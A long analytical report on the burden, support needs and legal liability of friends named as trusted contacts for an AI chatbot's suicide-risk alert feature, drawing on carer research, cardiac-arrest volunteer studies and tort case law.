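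More than half of the Australian carers (54.5%) felt they had little or no adequate support, and only 18.9% felt well supported. Each step up the five-point support scale went with a burden score 2.8 points lower, or about 11 points from bottom to top, after the researchers adjusted for closeness, distress and other differences. Confidence in supporting the person also went with a lower burden, but confidence in talking to them about the attempt had no separate link to burden. So a course that teaches only how to ask about suicide might do little to reduce the contact's strain in the months that follow.

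A single survey can't show that support reduced carers' distress, though Maple and colleagues describe it that way. Very distressed carers may rate the same help as less adequate. The survey does give some reason to doubt that the burden soon eases by itself, because the time since the last attempt accounted for only about 1% of the variation in carers' scores.

*Caring for a friend or family member who has experienced suicidal behaviour* (Marshall, Sansom and colleagues, 2023) is a systematic review of 19 interview and survey studies. Carers in 13 of the studies described intense watchfulness. One mother tiptoed into her daughter's room to see whether the blankets were moving up and down, and often went home at lunchtime to check on her. Carers lost sleep, and some felt anxious all day. Because of stigma, relatives and neighbours shunned some carers, who then had fewer people to talk to.

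The other review, *A Systematic Review of the Experiences and Support Needs of Informal Caregivers* (Lavers, Andriessen and Krysinska, 2022), covered 21 studies. In one study, 57% of those who had given emotional or practical help called it a burden. In another, 28% of relatives had less leisure time and a third could never spend time alone. These figures are only a rough guide, since the reviewers judged just one of the four quantitative studies to be of good quality. Carers also found it hard to manage the risk without damaging their relationship with the person. Parents fell out with each other, sometimes because one wanted to talk about what had happened and the other didn't.

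Carers commonly reported depression and anxiety, though caring may not have caused all of it. Lavers and colleagues cite a Swedish researcher who found that most of the carers she studied had psychiatric problems of their own, including previous suicide attempts. A close friend named as a contact may have similar problems.

Carers often lacked basic support. One said there had been nobody to turn to. Others said it would have helped if a professional had asked whether they were coping at home.

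Most of these carers were parents or partners, and many had lived through an attempt. A contact may instead get one alert about suicidal thoughts and find that the person already has good care. The research on carers therefore describes the harder situations a contact might face, but a friend should still know about them before accepting.

### Friends and housemates

Little of the research on carers is about friends. They can leave more easily than a parent can, but professionals are less likely to tell them anything, and they may never think of themselves as carers. The best evidence about them comes from students.

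The British charity Student Minds studied 79 university students who were supporting a friend with mental health difficulties. According to the charity's *Looking After a Mate*, the students often found it stressful not to know how best to help, and they needed more support themselves. In *Student mental health*, the charity's founder, Byrom (2016), quotes one student who had felt unable to support their friend, then frustrated, then angry with themselves. The study was small and covered mental health difficulties in general, so it can't show how common these feelings are after a friend's suicidal crisis.

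Cartwright, Edwards-Bailey and colleagues (2023) interviewed 24 people who supported students who self-harm, including friends, relatives and professionals. Many felt they had to be available all the time, and some went with the student to emergency departments. Housemates found it particularly hard to set limits, because they couldn't go home at the end of the evening. Some friendships ended under the pressure, especially where one friend had provided most of the support. A few supporters who had also self-harmed found that helping worsened their own mental health, while others were comforted to meet someone with similar experiences.

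A larger survey suggests that friends feel the strain of caring, as relatives do. *Does It Matter Who You Provide Care for* draws on a national student survey in which about 2,000 students, or 5.4%, had caring responsibilities, and 1.8% of all students cared for someone outside their family. Student carers had more mental health problems than other students. Those caring for a partner had the most, while those caring for a relative and those caring for someone outside the family differed little. The students answered only once, so some may have had these problems before they began caring.

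Secrecy is a particular problem for younger friends. *Adolescent Young Carers Who Provide Help and Support to Friends* found that adolescents caring for a friend had less support, from professionals or anyone else, than those caring for a relative. The paper suggests that some told nobody because they distrusted adults or were afraid of betraying the friend. Friends do sometimes feel betrayed. One American student in Marshall and colleagues' review, who had told a suicidal friend's family, said the friend "felt I betrayed their trust, but I did it anyway".

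Trusted Contact is for adults only, but a 19-year-old housemate may feel just as bound to keep the secret. The two friends could agree at the start on one person the contact may confide in. OpenAI could suggest this in the invitation and state plainly that the contact is allowed to get support for themselves.

### Volunteers whom an app sends to cardiac arrests

Several countries already use phone alerts to send laypeople to emergencies. In Denmark, when a dispatcher suspects a cardiac arrest, an app called HeartRunner alerts nearby volunteers to start resuscitation or fetch a defibrillator. *Immediate psychological impact on citizen responders dispatched through a mobile application* (Kragh, Andelius and colleagues, 2021) analysed replies from 5,395 volunteers who had accepted an alert in and around Copenhagen. Of these, 68.6% reported no psychological effect, 24.7% a mild one, 5.5% a moderate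 one and 1.2% a severe one. Only six people wanted to leave the programme.

Volunteers who arrived before the ambulance reported a severe effect more often than those who arrived later (2.8% against 0.7%). The rate was also higher among people who had never taken a first aid course, at 3.8%, but that was two people out of 53.

In the Danish study, about 39% of the suspected cardiac arrests turned out not to be cardiac arrests. Of the volunteers who went to these false alarms, 1.0% reported a severe effect, compared with 1.4% of those who went to real cardiac arrests. Kragh's team reported this difference as statistically significant, but on their published counts (roughly 21 of 2,025 and 46 of 3,370) it could easily be due to chance. Many of the false alarms were probably still medical emergencies, so they may have been more upsetting than a mistaken alert about a song lyric. Even so, a company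 shouldn't assume that false alarms don't upset contacts.

Studies in other countries had similar results. *Psychological impact on first responders dispatched to out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Ganter, Ruf and colleagues, 2025) screened German volunteers for signs of psychological harm. One of 190 reached the threshold for concern after a week, and none of 132 did after four weeks, but all of these volunteers had medical qualifications. *The Psychological Impact of Attending Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest in Volunteer Lay Responders* (du Toit, Botsford and Copson, 2026) reviewed 12 studies from seven countries and concluded that severe effects were uncommon, though some volunteers had mild to moderate distress.

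These results indicate that a message calling a layperson to an emergency doesn't usually do lasting harm. But what follows the alert may be harder on a contact than on a volunteer, because the contact lacks nearly all the things that might protect a volunteer.

| | Danish volunteer | Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship to the person | Usually a stranger | Friend or relative |
| People alerted | About 16 on average | One |
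| Professional help | An ambulance is already on its way | None unless somebody calls for it |
| Preparation | 99% had taken a first aid course | An invitation and online advice |
| When it ends | When the ambulance crew takes over | Possibly not for months |
| Follow-up | A survey after 90 minutes, then a call from a nurse if the effect was severe | None in OpenAI's published instructions |

For *One out of three bystanders of out-of-hospital cardiac arrests*, Brinkrolf, Metelmann and colleagues (2021) interviewed 89 people in Münster, Germany, who had witnessed a cardiac arrest, 54 of them relatives of the patient. After a few weeks, 30% showed signs of struggling to come to terms with it, such as flashbacks or guilt. The share was 37% among those who knew the patient and 22% among strangers, though the numbers were too small to rule out chance. The researchers sorted people's own descriptions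 of their feelings into categories instead of using an established test, so the 30% can't be compared directly with the Danish 1.2%. The people in Münster had also seen someone collapse, which a contact usually won't have.

### If the person dies

Someone may die by suicide after an alert even if their contact did everything well. The warning signs that bereaved people described to Owens and colleagues were mostly ambiguous, but a contact would have an explicit message with the time on it. A contact who slept through the alert, or believed the person who said "I'm fine", might reread that message for years. If no alert came, the contact might instead feel guilty for having assumed that the person was safe.

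Carers often feel guilty even when the person survives. In six of the 19 studies that Marshall and colleagues reviewed, carers felt guilty about failing to prevent suicidal behaviour, and parents felt this most strongly. *Experiences and perceptions of lay bystanders responding to out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* describes a similar reaction in some rescuers, who kept asking themselves whether a different response would have changed the outcome, though others adjusted without lasting distress.

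People who lose someone to suicide are also more likely to attempt it themselves. In 2016, the British psychiatrist Alexandra Pitman and her colleagues published a survey of 3,432 university students and staff aged 18 to 40 who had lost a close friend or relative. Those bereaved by suicide had 65% higher odds of having attempted suicide since the death than those bereaved by sudden natural causes. The link was about as strong for people unrelated to the person who died as for blood relatives. The participants were volunteers, and close friends often share the same difficulties, so grief may not explain the whole difference. Even so, it would be a mistake to offer help only to the family.

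A bereaved contact should hear that most people who are the subject of an alert will not die by suicide. This may not comfort them much at first, but guilt often rests on the belief that the outcome was obvious. An automatic message from the company the next morning asking how the conversation went would be cruel if the person had died overnight, so every message to a contact should include a way to reach a human who can stop further messages and direct the contact to bereavement support.

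### More than one contact, and fewer repeat alerts

The most obvious way to reduce the burden is to share the role among several people. *Follow-up on volunteer responders dispatched for out-of-hospital cardiac arrests* (Kragh, Gregers and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Danish programme alerted volunteers 177,866 times for 10,819 suspected cardiac arrests, and that they accepted about 35% of the time. A volunteer who is putting a child to bed can ignore the alarm, knowing that about 15 other people probably have it too, whereas a sole contact has no one else to rely on.

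Company may also help people cope afterwards. In Münster, 40% of those who had been the only bystander showed signs of struggling, compared with 27% of those who had others with them, though this difference could again be due to chance.

A main contact with a reserve, as suggested earlier, would work better than having contacts take turns, such as each covering one week in three. Taking turns would spread the work evenly, but the second alert might go to someone who knew nothing about the first, and the person at risk would have to explain everything again. The main contact could switch alerts to the reserve before a holiday or when they need a break.

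Limits on repeat alerts would matter only to the few contacts whose friend is in crisis again and again, since most contacts would rarely get even one alert. Nobody seems to have tested such limits. A simple cap might increase the burden, because carers already respond to uncertainty by watching more closely, and a contact who knew that the alerts had stopped might start checking on the friend every day.

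If a second alert comes within a month, that would be a good time to ask the contact whether they want to keep receiving alerts, share them with the reserve contact or hand them over entirely. The service should also treat a second alert as a sign that the person at risk needs more help than one friend can give, and encourage that person to find it.

### A helpline and a follow-up call

Crisis lines already advise people who are worried about a friend. A separate helpline for contacts would be worth having only if it did more, such as explaining what an alert does and doesn't mean, or talking to the contact a week later about how they are sleeping. Weak evidence from Münster suggests that professional guidance also protects the helper. Among bystanders whom an emergency dispatcher had talked through resuscitation, 20% showed signs of struggling, compared with 40% of those who received no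 guidance. The researchers couldn't assign guidance at random, and those who received it were also more likely to have attempted resuscitation, so the guidance may not have made the difference.

A helpline helps only the contacts who ring it. The German app has a button for requesting a debriefing, and 87% of the volunteers whom Ganter and colleagues surveyed knew about it but hadn't used it. The programme received one request during the study. Most of these volunteers were fine, so the low use isn't necessarily a failure, but the button is a poor way to find the few who weren't. About half of the volunteers had talked to someone close to them instead, but a contact may feel unable to do that without giving away the friend's secret.

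The Danish programme sends every volunteer a short survey 90 minutes after the alarm and offers those who report a severe effect a call from a trained health professional. Of the first 55 people to have that call, the programme judged one to be at risk of post-traumatic stress and advised further help. PulsePoint, an American alert app, also surveys volunteers. According to PulsePoint's *Responder Mental Health*, the app immediately notifies a mental health contact at the local emergency agency when a volunteer's survey shows moderate or severe distress.

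For contacts, the Danish approach seems better than the lighter one used by the British pilot scheme in *RescQ™*. The British scheme sends bystanders a single message with a link to a support website, where they can ask a liaison officer to get in touch. It sends no reminders, because the organisers don't want to intrude. But carers said they would have valued being asked whether they were coping, and a friend who doesn't think of themselves as a carer is unlikely to look for a carers' website.

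Follow-up would need only a small staff. If contacts were affected as rarely as the Danish volunteers, about 15 a week would need a call, based on the 1,280 weekly alerts in the earlier worked example. If they were affected as often as the bystanders in Münster, nearly 390 would. At half an hour each, the higher number of calls would take about 195 hours a week, or the work of five or six people.

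How much the calls would help is less certain. In *Carer preparedness improved by providing a supportive educational intervention for carers*, a trial with 188 people caring for someone with a brain tumour, nurses assessed carers' needs, gave them a folder of information, visited them at home and then rang them monthly for up to a year. The carers who got this help felt better prepared but were no less distressed than those who didn't. This makes sense, since the person they cared for still had a tumour. A contact whose friend is still suicidal will also keep worrying, however kind the caller is.

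*Bystanders and Close Ones in Unsuccessful Resuscitation* describes the evidence on single debriefing sessions as mixed and favours follow-up that people can choose, so the caller shouldn't press the contact to relive the evening. It would be more useful to ask how they are sleeping, what they have taken on, and whether they have anyone to talk to. The caller should also ask only about the contact. If OpenAI used these calls to find out how the person at risk was doing, the contact would become an informant, which the person at risk never agreed to.

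Follow-up would matter even more if a company stopped checking alerts before sending them. In *Integrating smartwatch-based out-of-hospital cardiac arrest detection into resuscitation systems*, volunteers discussed alarms that a patient's watch would send them without a dispatcher filtering them first. They expected more distressing call-outs and stressed that they would need good aftercare.

Some contacts will need more support than a call. *Words Left Unspoken*, a study of people supporting someone who had survived a suicide attempt, recommends peer support groups, where carers can speak freely. These groups might suit contacts who can't talk to mutual friends. *What Is Helpful and What Is Challenging for the Caregivers*, a review about carers of suicidal young people, suggests that respite care could also help, but warns that mental health services in many regions are already stretched.

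### Stepping down and handing over

People find caring harder when they feel they had no choice about it. *Impact of an Individualized Physical Activity Intervention on Improving Mental Health Outcomes*, a trial with relatives of people with dementia, lists that feeling among the known risk factors for burden. Trusted Contact is voluntary, but withdrawing after an alert can feel like abandoning someone when they most need help, so a contact may stay on long after they want to stop.

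The role could end after a year unless both people renew it. A contact who no longer wanted it could then let it lapse without having to explain or reject anyone. This might leave the person at risk with no contact, so the service should remind them well before the role ends and help them choose someone else. Volunteers in Denmark can leave when they like, and 7,317 cancelled their registration in just over five years. The programme continued, but it had tens of thousands of other volunteers to call on.

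Contacts probably get the most relief from handing over to professionals. In Marshall and colleagues' review, some carers felt profound relief when someone else took on part of the responsibility. One had been anxious at home and at work until the person they cared for went into hospital, "because I knew: they will take care of him". Lavers and colleagues describe a study in which 53% of carers wanted joint counselling with the person they were supporting.

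The contact often can't hand the person over to a professional. One carer who looked for a psychologist the day after a suicide attempt was told everywhere that the wait was six months. In ten of the studies that Marshall's team reviewed, carers had trouble communicating with professionals, and some felt that staff took information from them but gave none back. This is usually harder for a friend than for a parent or partner. The contact can make it easier by asking the person at risk early on for consent to talk with their doctor.

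Deciding when the extra duty ends also helps. A reasonable point would be when the person has had a first appointment and at least one other person close to them knows what is happening. After that, the contact can go back to being a friend, which is still valuable. One relative in the review thought it was enough "just to sit and watch TV together".

### What a provider should measure

A company that sends alerts knows who received one and when, so it could replace much of this guesswork within a year or two. Taking part should be voluntary, and an independent team should hold the answers. The team should measure:

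1. The contact's distress and sleep when they accept the role, then a day, a week, a month and three months after an alert.
2. The hours they spend helping, and any work they miss.
3. Whether they reached the person, and how long it took for a professional to become involved.
4. Whether they had anyone they could talk to about it.
5. How many withdrew, and whether the two people are still in touch.
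6. How many accepted a follow-up call, and how they fared compared with contacts who weren't offered one.
7. Whether they would want to receive the alert if they could choose again.

Some contacts will already be struggling when they accept, and without the first measurement the company might blame the alert for distress that came before it. The team should also report results separately for false alarms, repeat alerts, and contacts who live with the person at risk, because the average could look healthy even if a small group was doing very badly.

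A survey with a low response rate could miss the same group. About a quarter of the Danish volunteers who accepted an alarm never answered the question about how it affected them, and those who didn't answer were younger on average. Among those who did, volunteers under 30 were about twice as likely as older ones to report a severe effect. The team should therefore telephone some of the contacts who don't answer the survey.

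### Friends who would rather know

Many friends would probably say they would accept this burden in order to be told. A friend who gets no alert still has to live with the consequences of a crisis. Sophie Rottenberg's best friend learned how bad things had been only after Sophie's death. A fair account of the burden has to compare contacts who receive an alert with friends who find out too late, as well as with friends who never have to worry.

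Helping can also be rewarding. Lavers and colleagues describe a study in which young people who had supported a suicidal friend often felt "honoured" to do it and thought it had been good for the friendship overall. They also knew they needed to involve an adult when the danger became serious.

There is some experimental evidence that shielding people can do harm. *Bystanders and Close Ones in Unsuccessful Resuscitation* reports a randomised trial in which ambulance crews offered some relatives the chance to be present during resuscitation. Three months later, those relatives had fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress than relatives who hadn't had the offer. All of them already knew about the cardiac arrest, so the trial tested offering people the chance to be present rather than warning them, but it does count against the idea that keeping people away from a crisis is always kinder.

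Nobody appears to have asked friends whether they would want a message like this from an AI company. Those who accept the invitation to be a contact have partly answered, but before they knew what the role would involve. Contacts who have been through an alert could give a much better answer. Somebody should ask them, including months later, because a friend who was glad to make one phone call may feel differently after three months of broken sleep. If nearly all of them said they would want to know again, that would be a reason to send the alert, but the company would still have to help them afterwards.

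## Who is accountable when the contact does not act

In its published sample alert, OpenAI assures the contact, "You're not responsible for keeping them safe". For most friends this is probably a fair description of American law. But although OpenAI can decide what it asks of a contact, it can't decide how a court would judge the contact's conduct, and it has even less say over what friends owe each other or whom a grieving family blames.

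OpenAI's wording isn't consistent either. In the main text of its guidance, it tells contacts they are "not solely responsible" for the person's safety, which suggests they are partly responsible. Further down, it says the role doesn't make them responsible for it. If a case reached court, the family's lawyer would quote the first statement against the contact, whose lawyer would respond with the second, so OpenAI should delete "solely".

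The statement has some legal value. Someone who offers help is usually liable only for the help they took on, and OpenAI's wording is evidence that the contact took on very little. But any claim would come from the person at risk or their family, and OpenAI can't give up that claim for them, though a legislature could remove it. Maryland requires school staff to train in responding to suicide risk, but under the statute, as reproduced by LegalFix, this requirement doesn't impose a duty of care on staff who complete the training. No legislature appears to have protected the contacts of AI services in this way.

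### No general duty to rescue

In common-law systems, such as those of England and most of the United States, people have no general duty to rescue others. A strong swimmer who watches a stranger drown is not liable for the death. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, sets out exceptions in its Restatement of Torts. A duty can arise from a special relationship, such as that of "a school with its students", or from an undertaking, which means taking on the task of protecting someone. The institute's list of special relationships does not include friendship.

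Even regular counselling may not create a legal duty to act. Kenneth Nally was 24 when he died by suicide in 1979, three weeks after an earlier attempt. In hospital after that attempt, he had told two pastors from his Los Angeles church that he was sorry he had survived. They told nobody, apparently assuming that the staff knew how unwell he was. His parents sued the church, but California's Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Nally v. Grace Community Church*. Chief Justice Lucas (1988) wrote that knowing about a danger doesn't by itself create a duty to prevent it. The court refused to require pastors and other counsellors who aren't licensed therapists to refer suicidal people to professionals.

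The pastors knew far more about Nally than an alert would tell a contact, and he had arranged to stay with one of them after leaving hospital. If they owed him no duty, a friend who receives a short alert is unlikely to owe one. However, a contact may be the only person who knows of the risk, whereas five physicians and a psychiatrist also examined Nally in those weeks. Their involvement helped persuade the court that the link between the pastors' conduct and his death was tenuous.

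Schools have a greater duty to act. Nicole Eisel, a 13-year-old in Maryland, died in 1988 in an apparent murder-suicide pact with another girl. According to her father's complaint, her friends had told a school counsellor that she meant to kill herself. Two counsellors asked Nicole about it, accepted her denial and didn't tell her parents. In *Eisel v. Board of Education*, Judge Rodowsky (1991) held that school counsellors must use reasonable means to prevent a suicide once they have notice of a pupil's intent. He agreed with the father that a phone call would have been enough. The court decided only whether the counsellors could owe a duty, and sent the case back without ruling on whether they had been careless.

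The duty that Massachusetts places on universities is narrower. Goodwin (2018), the law firm that defended the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) after a student's suicide, quotes the state's highest court as starting from the principle that "there is no duty to prevent another from committing suicide". Justia's *Nguyen v. Massachusetts Institute of Technology* explains that the court accepted that a university can owe a student such a duty in some circumstances, but found that MIT did not owe one in that case. The duty applies only if the university knows of a recent attempt or a stated plan. The university must then start its suicide prevention protocol or arrange professional care and, if the student refuses care, tell the student's emergency contact. The rule does not require the emergency contact to act.

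In December 2022 a trial judge applied the MIT rule to the death of Luke Tang, a Harvard student. The Massachusetts Superior Court's *Decision and Order on the Motion for Summary Judgment of the Defendants* dismissed the claims against Harvard and two of its deans. Harvard staff had got Tang into hospital the day after he disclosed a suicide attempt, and had rung his father. Over the following months he repeatedly denied being suicidal, and the judge didn't expect deans without clinical training to recognise that these denials were false. Nicole Eisel's denial counted for less, probably because she was a child. A contact whose adult friend insists he is fine is in a position more like the deans'.

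### Whether pressing "Accept" is an undertaking

Friendship alone is unlikely to create a legal duty, so a family suing a contact would probably argue that the contact had undertaken to help. Under section 323 of the second Restatement of Torts, someone who takes on a service that they should recognise as necessary for another person's protection must perform it with reasonable care. If they don't, they are liable for the resulting physical harm if their failure increased the risk of it or if the other person was harmed because they relied on the service.

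Suppose Dana, the contact in the earlier example, had opened the alert about Leo and done nothing. Leo's family would first have to show that pressing "Accept" was an undertaking. Dana had agreed to check in and offer support, which sounds like a service. But she hadn't started providing it, and section 323 expressly leaves open whether a promise alone is enough. The family would also have to deal with OpenAI's statement that she wasn't responsible for Leo's safety.

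They would then need to show that her acceptance had made Leo's position worse. Their best argument is that he could name only one contact, so Dana took a place that might have gone to Priya, who lives nearby. He might also have stopped confiding in other people because he expected Dana to hear if he was in danger. But OpenAI warns users that a contact may not always be available and that they shouldn't rely on the feature alone. That warning would make it hard to show that Leo had reasonably relied on Dana.

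A claim based only on the contact having chosen "Accept" would therefore probably fail in most American states. No court appears to have ruled on any claim against someone who received an AI welfare alert.

### Starting to help and then stopping

Under the common law, a contact who helps carelessly can face greater liability than one who ignores the alert. In 1966 a group of boys in Michigan badly beat 18-year-old Richard Farwell. His friend David Siegrist, who was 16, gave him ice and drove him around for about two hours. Siegrist then parked outside the home of Farwell's grandparents, could not wake him and left him there. Farwell died three days later, and a jury awarded his father $15,000.

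In *Farwell v. Keaton* (1976), the Michigan Supreme Court reinstated that award by three votes to two. Justice Levin wrote for the majority that Siegrist had to use reasonable care because he had begun to help. Levin also found that Siegrist would have owed Farwell help even if he hadn't begun, because two companions on an evening out had a special relationship. The dissenting judges thought Siegrist couldn't have known how serious the injury was, and that the majority was turning a moral obligation into a legal one.

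The *Farwell* decision should worry contacts most, particularly in Michigan. According to the State Bar of Michigan's *Estate of Kenworthy v. Misch* (2025), an appeal court compared a recent wrongful-death claim with *Farwell* and ruled that the trial judge was wrong to dismiss the claim. But a contact at the other end of a phone has much less control than Siegrist, who was with his friend all evening and left him where nobody would find him before morning.

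Other courts have been more lenient toward people who step in. In *Krieg v. Massey* (Justice Weber, 1989), an apartment manager in her seventies took a dangerous object from a new tenant but left it where he could still reach it. He died by suicide about an hour later. Montana's Supreme Court found that she had no duty to prevent his death, and that she had in any case left him no worse off.

The New York Court of Appeals' 2026 decision in *Beadell v Eros Management* concerns events closer to what happens after an alert. According to the court, Noah Beadell was attending a conference in Manhattan when he told his family in another state that he was having suicidal thoughts. They rang his hotel at 6.40 p.m. to ask staff to check on him, and six minutes later staff reported that he "appeared fine". He kept sending alarming messages, so the family rang again at 7.12. Courthouse News reports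 that the manager called back at 7.26 to confirm that they wanted the police, and that staff rang 911 at 7.37. Beadell died by suicide after officers reached his room.

In *Beadell v Eros Mgt. Realty LLC* (2026), Beadell's family argued that the hotel had taken on a duty by agreeing to help. Judge Cannataro's majority opinion drew a long dissent. According to the New York Appellate Digest, the court found that the hotel had taken on and met a duty to check on Beadell, but had not taken on a duty to call for emergency help immediately. A helper can be liable only if they left the person in "a more vulnerable position" than if they had done nothing. On this reasoning, a contact who agrees to make one phone call hasn't agreed to manage the whole crisis.

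False reassurance is riskier than not acting. Justia's *O'Malley v. Hospitality Staffing Solutions* describes a husband in California who couldn't reach his wife and asked her hotel to check the room. A maintenance worker reported that nobody was there. Hours later the husband found her on the floor after a brain aneurysm. An appeal court decided in 2018 that a jury could consider whether the check had been careless. The California Court of Appeal (2023) upheld a judgment for the couple against another company. The Association of Southern California Defense Counsel wrote to ask for a review of the 2018 decision, objecting that it exposed to liability anyone who agrees to check on someone "out of common courtesy".

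The lawyers were protecting their clients, but their argument has some merit. If Priya knocks at Leo's door, gets no answer and tells Dana that he is fine, Dana may call off other help, which would leave Leo worse off than if Priya had stayed at home. Priya should report exactly what she did. A contact who needs to stop helping should also tell someone, so that nobody keeps relying on them.

Leo's family would also have to prove that the failure caused his death. In *Farwell*, a neurosurgeon testified that someone in that condition who sees a doctor in time has an 85% to 88% chance of survival. Nobody can give a figure like that for a phone call from a friend. Civil courts generally require proof that causation is more likely than not, and the research on nominated supporters and gatekeepers doesn't come close to showing that one call would probably have prevented a particular suicide. Weber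 also relied on the traditional rule that suicide is a deliberate act for which others aren't legally responsible, although Rodowsky refused to apply that rule automatically to adolescents.

The judges in the *Nally*, Harvard and *Beadell* cases all feared that liability would discourage people from helping. This was a prediction, but the Indiana survey of school staff mentioned earlier supports it. A contact who fears a lawsuit might decide it is safest never to open the message.

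### Countries that require people to help

In Germany and France, failing to help can be a crime. Under section 323c of the German Criminal Code, someone who doesn't give necessary help in an accident or emergency, when they could reasonably be expected to, faces up to a year in prison. Under article 223-6 of the French Penal Code, someone who deliberately fails to help a person in danger, when they could help or call for help without risk, faces up to five years in prison and a fine of €75,000.

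Both offences require a deliberate failure, so a contact who slept through an alert would not be guilty. A contact who read it and ignored it would have a weaker defence, though OpenAI's message mentions only a possible concern, which may not be enough to show that the contact knew of an emergency. If Leo then texted Dana that he was about to act, it would be much harder for her to deny that she knew. Ringing the emergency services would normally be enough if she couldn't safely do more herself.

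In 2019 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the acquittals of two doctors who had not tried to save people who had freely decided to die. But a friend can't judge from an alert whether someone has decided freely, so they should call for help. No German or French court appears to have ruled on an AI welfare alert.

A few American states have milder laws. Minnesota's requires a person at the scene of an emergency to give reasonable help, but a contact reading a text message is usually somewhere else.

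### Parents of minors

A parent has a duty to care for a child whether or not a company sends an alert, and Rodowsky's reasoning in *Eisel* depended on that duty. A call to Nicole's father could have helped because he had custody of her and, under Maryland law, could apply to have her admitted to hospital. A friend who gets an alert about an adult has no such power.

An alert is evidence of what a parent knew. A mother who reads three alerts about her son and does nothing could face a child neglect investigation, and she would find it hard to claim she had no warning. Her position would be very different if she had mishandled a single false alarm. OpenAI's statement that a trusted contact isn't responsible for the person's safety applies to adults helping adults, not to parents of minors.

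### What the company owes

An AI company has no general duty to rescue people either, but running an alert service looks much more like an undertaking than a contact pressing "Accept" does, because the company is already providing the service. Advocate's *Absent a special relationship between plaintiff and defendant, was there a "negligent undertaking"?* sets out California's test for services that protect a third person, which comes from section 324A of the Restatement. The claimant must show that the company took on such a service and failed to use reasonable care. As with section 323, increased risk or reliance can meet the remaining requirement.

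An argument based on reliance is easier to make against OpenAI than against Dana. ChatGPT tells Leo that it may notify her, so he might wait for her call instead of ringing someone else. Dana might have stopped checking on him every day because she expected an alert if things got worse. If a reviewer then carelessly left his conversation unread until morning, Leo could be worse off than if the feature didn't exist.

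OpenAI would have a reasonable defence, because courts don't automatically treat watching for danger as a promise to prevent harm. The California Court of Appeal sided with the owner of a shopping centre against a woman who argued that the owner had taken on a duty to her by hiring guards to detect and stop horseplay. In the Harvard case, the judge ruled that requiring Luke Tang to see a therapist was a condition of staying enrolled, not a service. OpenAI could also point to its warnings about relying on the feature. A missed crisis wouldn't by itself prove negligence, because reasonable care doesn't mean perfection.

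The MIT rule gives OpenAI its best argument that sending the alert is enough, because it lets a university meet its duty by telling the emergency contact. But the university must offer clinical care first, and in an emergency it must call the police or an ambulance. OpenAI gives users helpline numbers but doesn't arrange care. In *Eisel*, a call to the father would also have been enough, because he could act on it with a parent's authority.

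If OpenAI sent the alert properly, it would probably have kept its promise to alert Dana. ChatGPT's own replies to Leo could still have been unsafe, and if they had made his crisis worse, telling a friend afterwards would do little to excuse them.

### Chatbot laws and pending lawsuits

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the operator must refer them to a crisis service such as a hotline. People injured by a violation can sue, and from July 2027 operators must report their number of referrals each year. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires crisis referrals. Neither law requires operators to tell a friend or relative.

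Following SB 243 doesn't protect a company from other claims, because the law leaves existing duties in place. Legislatures took up many more chatbot bills in 2026, so they could still require companies to notify someone, probably for minors first.

Some families want courts to require these alerts. Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old from Texas who had used ChatGPT heavily, died by suicide in July 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in California that November, asking, among other things, for an order requiring the company to notify emergency contacts when users express suicidal thoughts. Trusted Contact meets only part of that demand, since it covers only users who turn it on. A compulsory version would reach more people, but it would also alert contacts whom some users never wanted to tell.

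No court appears to have decided yet whether an AI company must alert anyone, so the lawsuits show only what families are asking for. In February 2026, OpenAI said that lawyers planned to file new cases, which it expected to join the combined proceeding in California. It asked people to reserve judgement until the facts emerged.

### Whether alerts shift responsibility to a friend

Even if the contact is not legally liable, people could still blame them for not acting on an alert. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how people blame the nearest human when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over it. Elish's term compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

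The idea fits Trusted Contact well. OpenAI controls the detector, the review and the wording of the alert, and its reviewer has seen the conversation. Dana has seen none of it and isn't paid. Yet once she gets the alert, she is the only person outside the company who knows, and anything that goes wrong afterwards can look like her failure. Elish's examples include pilots and nuclear plant operators, who, unlike Dana, had training and some control over the machinery.

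OpenAI can answer that it presents the feature as "one of several layers of safeguards", alongside helplines and ChatGPT's own replies. The contact also accepts the role freely and can leave it. These are good points, although the quality of that consent is open to question. Without the alert, Dana might have known nothing and had no chance to help.

Which side is right depends on what the company would do if there were no contact. If it would do the same, the alert only adds a chance of help. But if the company treats the contact as a reason not to hire more reviewers or build a route to emergency help, it has moved part of its job to an unpaid friend. Outsiders can't easily tell which is happening, so OpenAI should publish what its staff do after sending an alert.

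### An alert read the next morning

Suppose OpenAI sends the alert at 11.50 p.m. Dana is asleep and reads it at 7 a.m. By then Leo is in hospital after a suicide attempt. The table shows how Dana's position would differ if she had acted otherwise, assuming she lives in a typical American state.

| What Dana did | Legal liability | Moral responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Slept with her phone off and rang Leo at seven | Almost certainly none | None for the delay |
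| Saw the alert at midnight and decided it could wait | Probably none | Some, because she could have rung him |
| Read it at seven and did nothing all day | Probably none | More, because she had agreed to check in |
| Told Priya at midnight that she was going to Leo's flat, then went to bed | A real risk if Priya stayed at home as a result | Serious, because she stopped someone else from helping |

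Being responsible for not ringing is different from being responsible for what Leo did. In the second and third rows, Dana broke a promise to a friend and may owe him an apology. That doesn't mean she caused the attempt, which might have happened even if she had rung.

OpenAI's reply to the objection is a good defense of Dana if she simply slept through the alert, since nobody had asked her to stay awake and the company had told Leo that she might not be available. It is a weaker defense of OpenAI. Between midnight and seven, Leo still had a chatbot and a helpline number, but the only other person who knew about the danger was a reviewer whose part in OpenAI's published process ends when the alert goes out. Many crises happen at night, so the company should plan for unread alerts as ordinary events.

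Dana had no way of knowing there was a message. OpenAI could at least find out whether she had opened it, for example with a confirmation link. After 20 minutes without an answer, ChatGPT could tell Leo that Dana hadn't seen the alert and urge him to ring a helpline or someone else. This would take very little effort, and he wouldn't be left thinking that she had read it and didn't care. OpenAI's published instructions don't describe such a step.

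A company might hesitate to add more steps because each could count as a further undertaking. The court in *Beadell* worried that liability would lead hotels to forbid their staff to help, and an AI company could similarly decide it is safer to offer no alerts. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by setting a clear standard of care for alert services and protecting companies that meet it.

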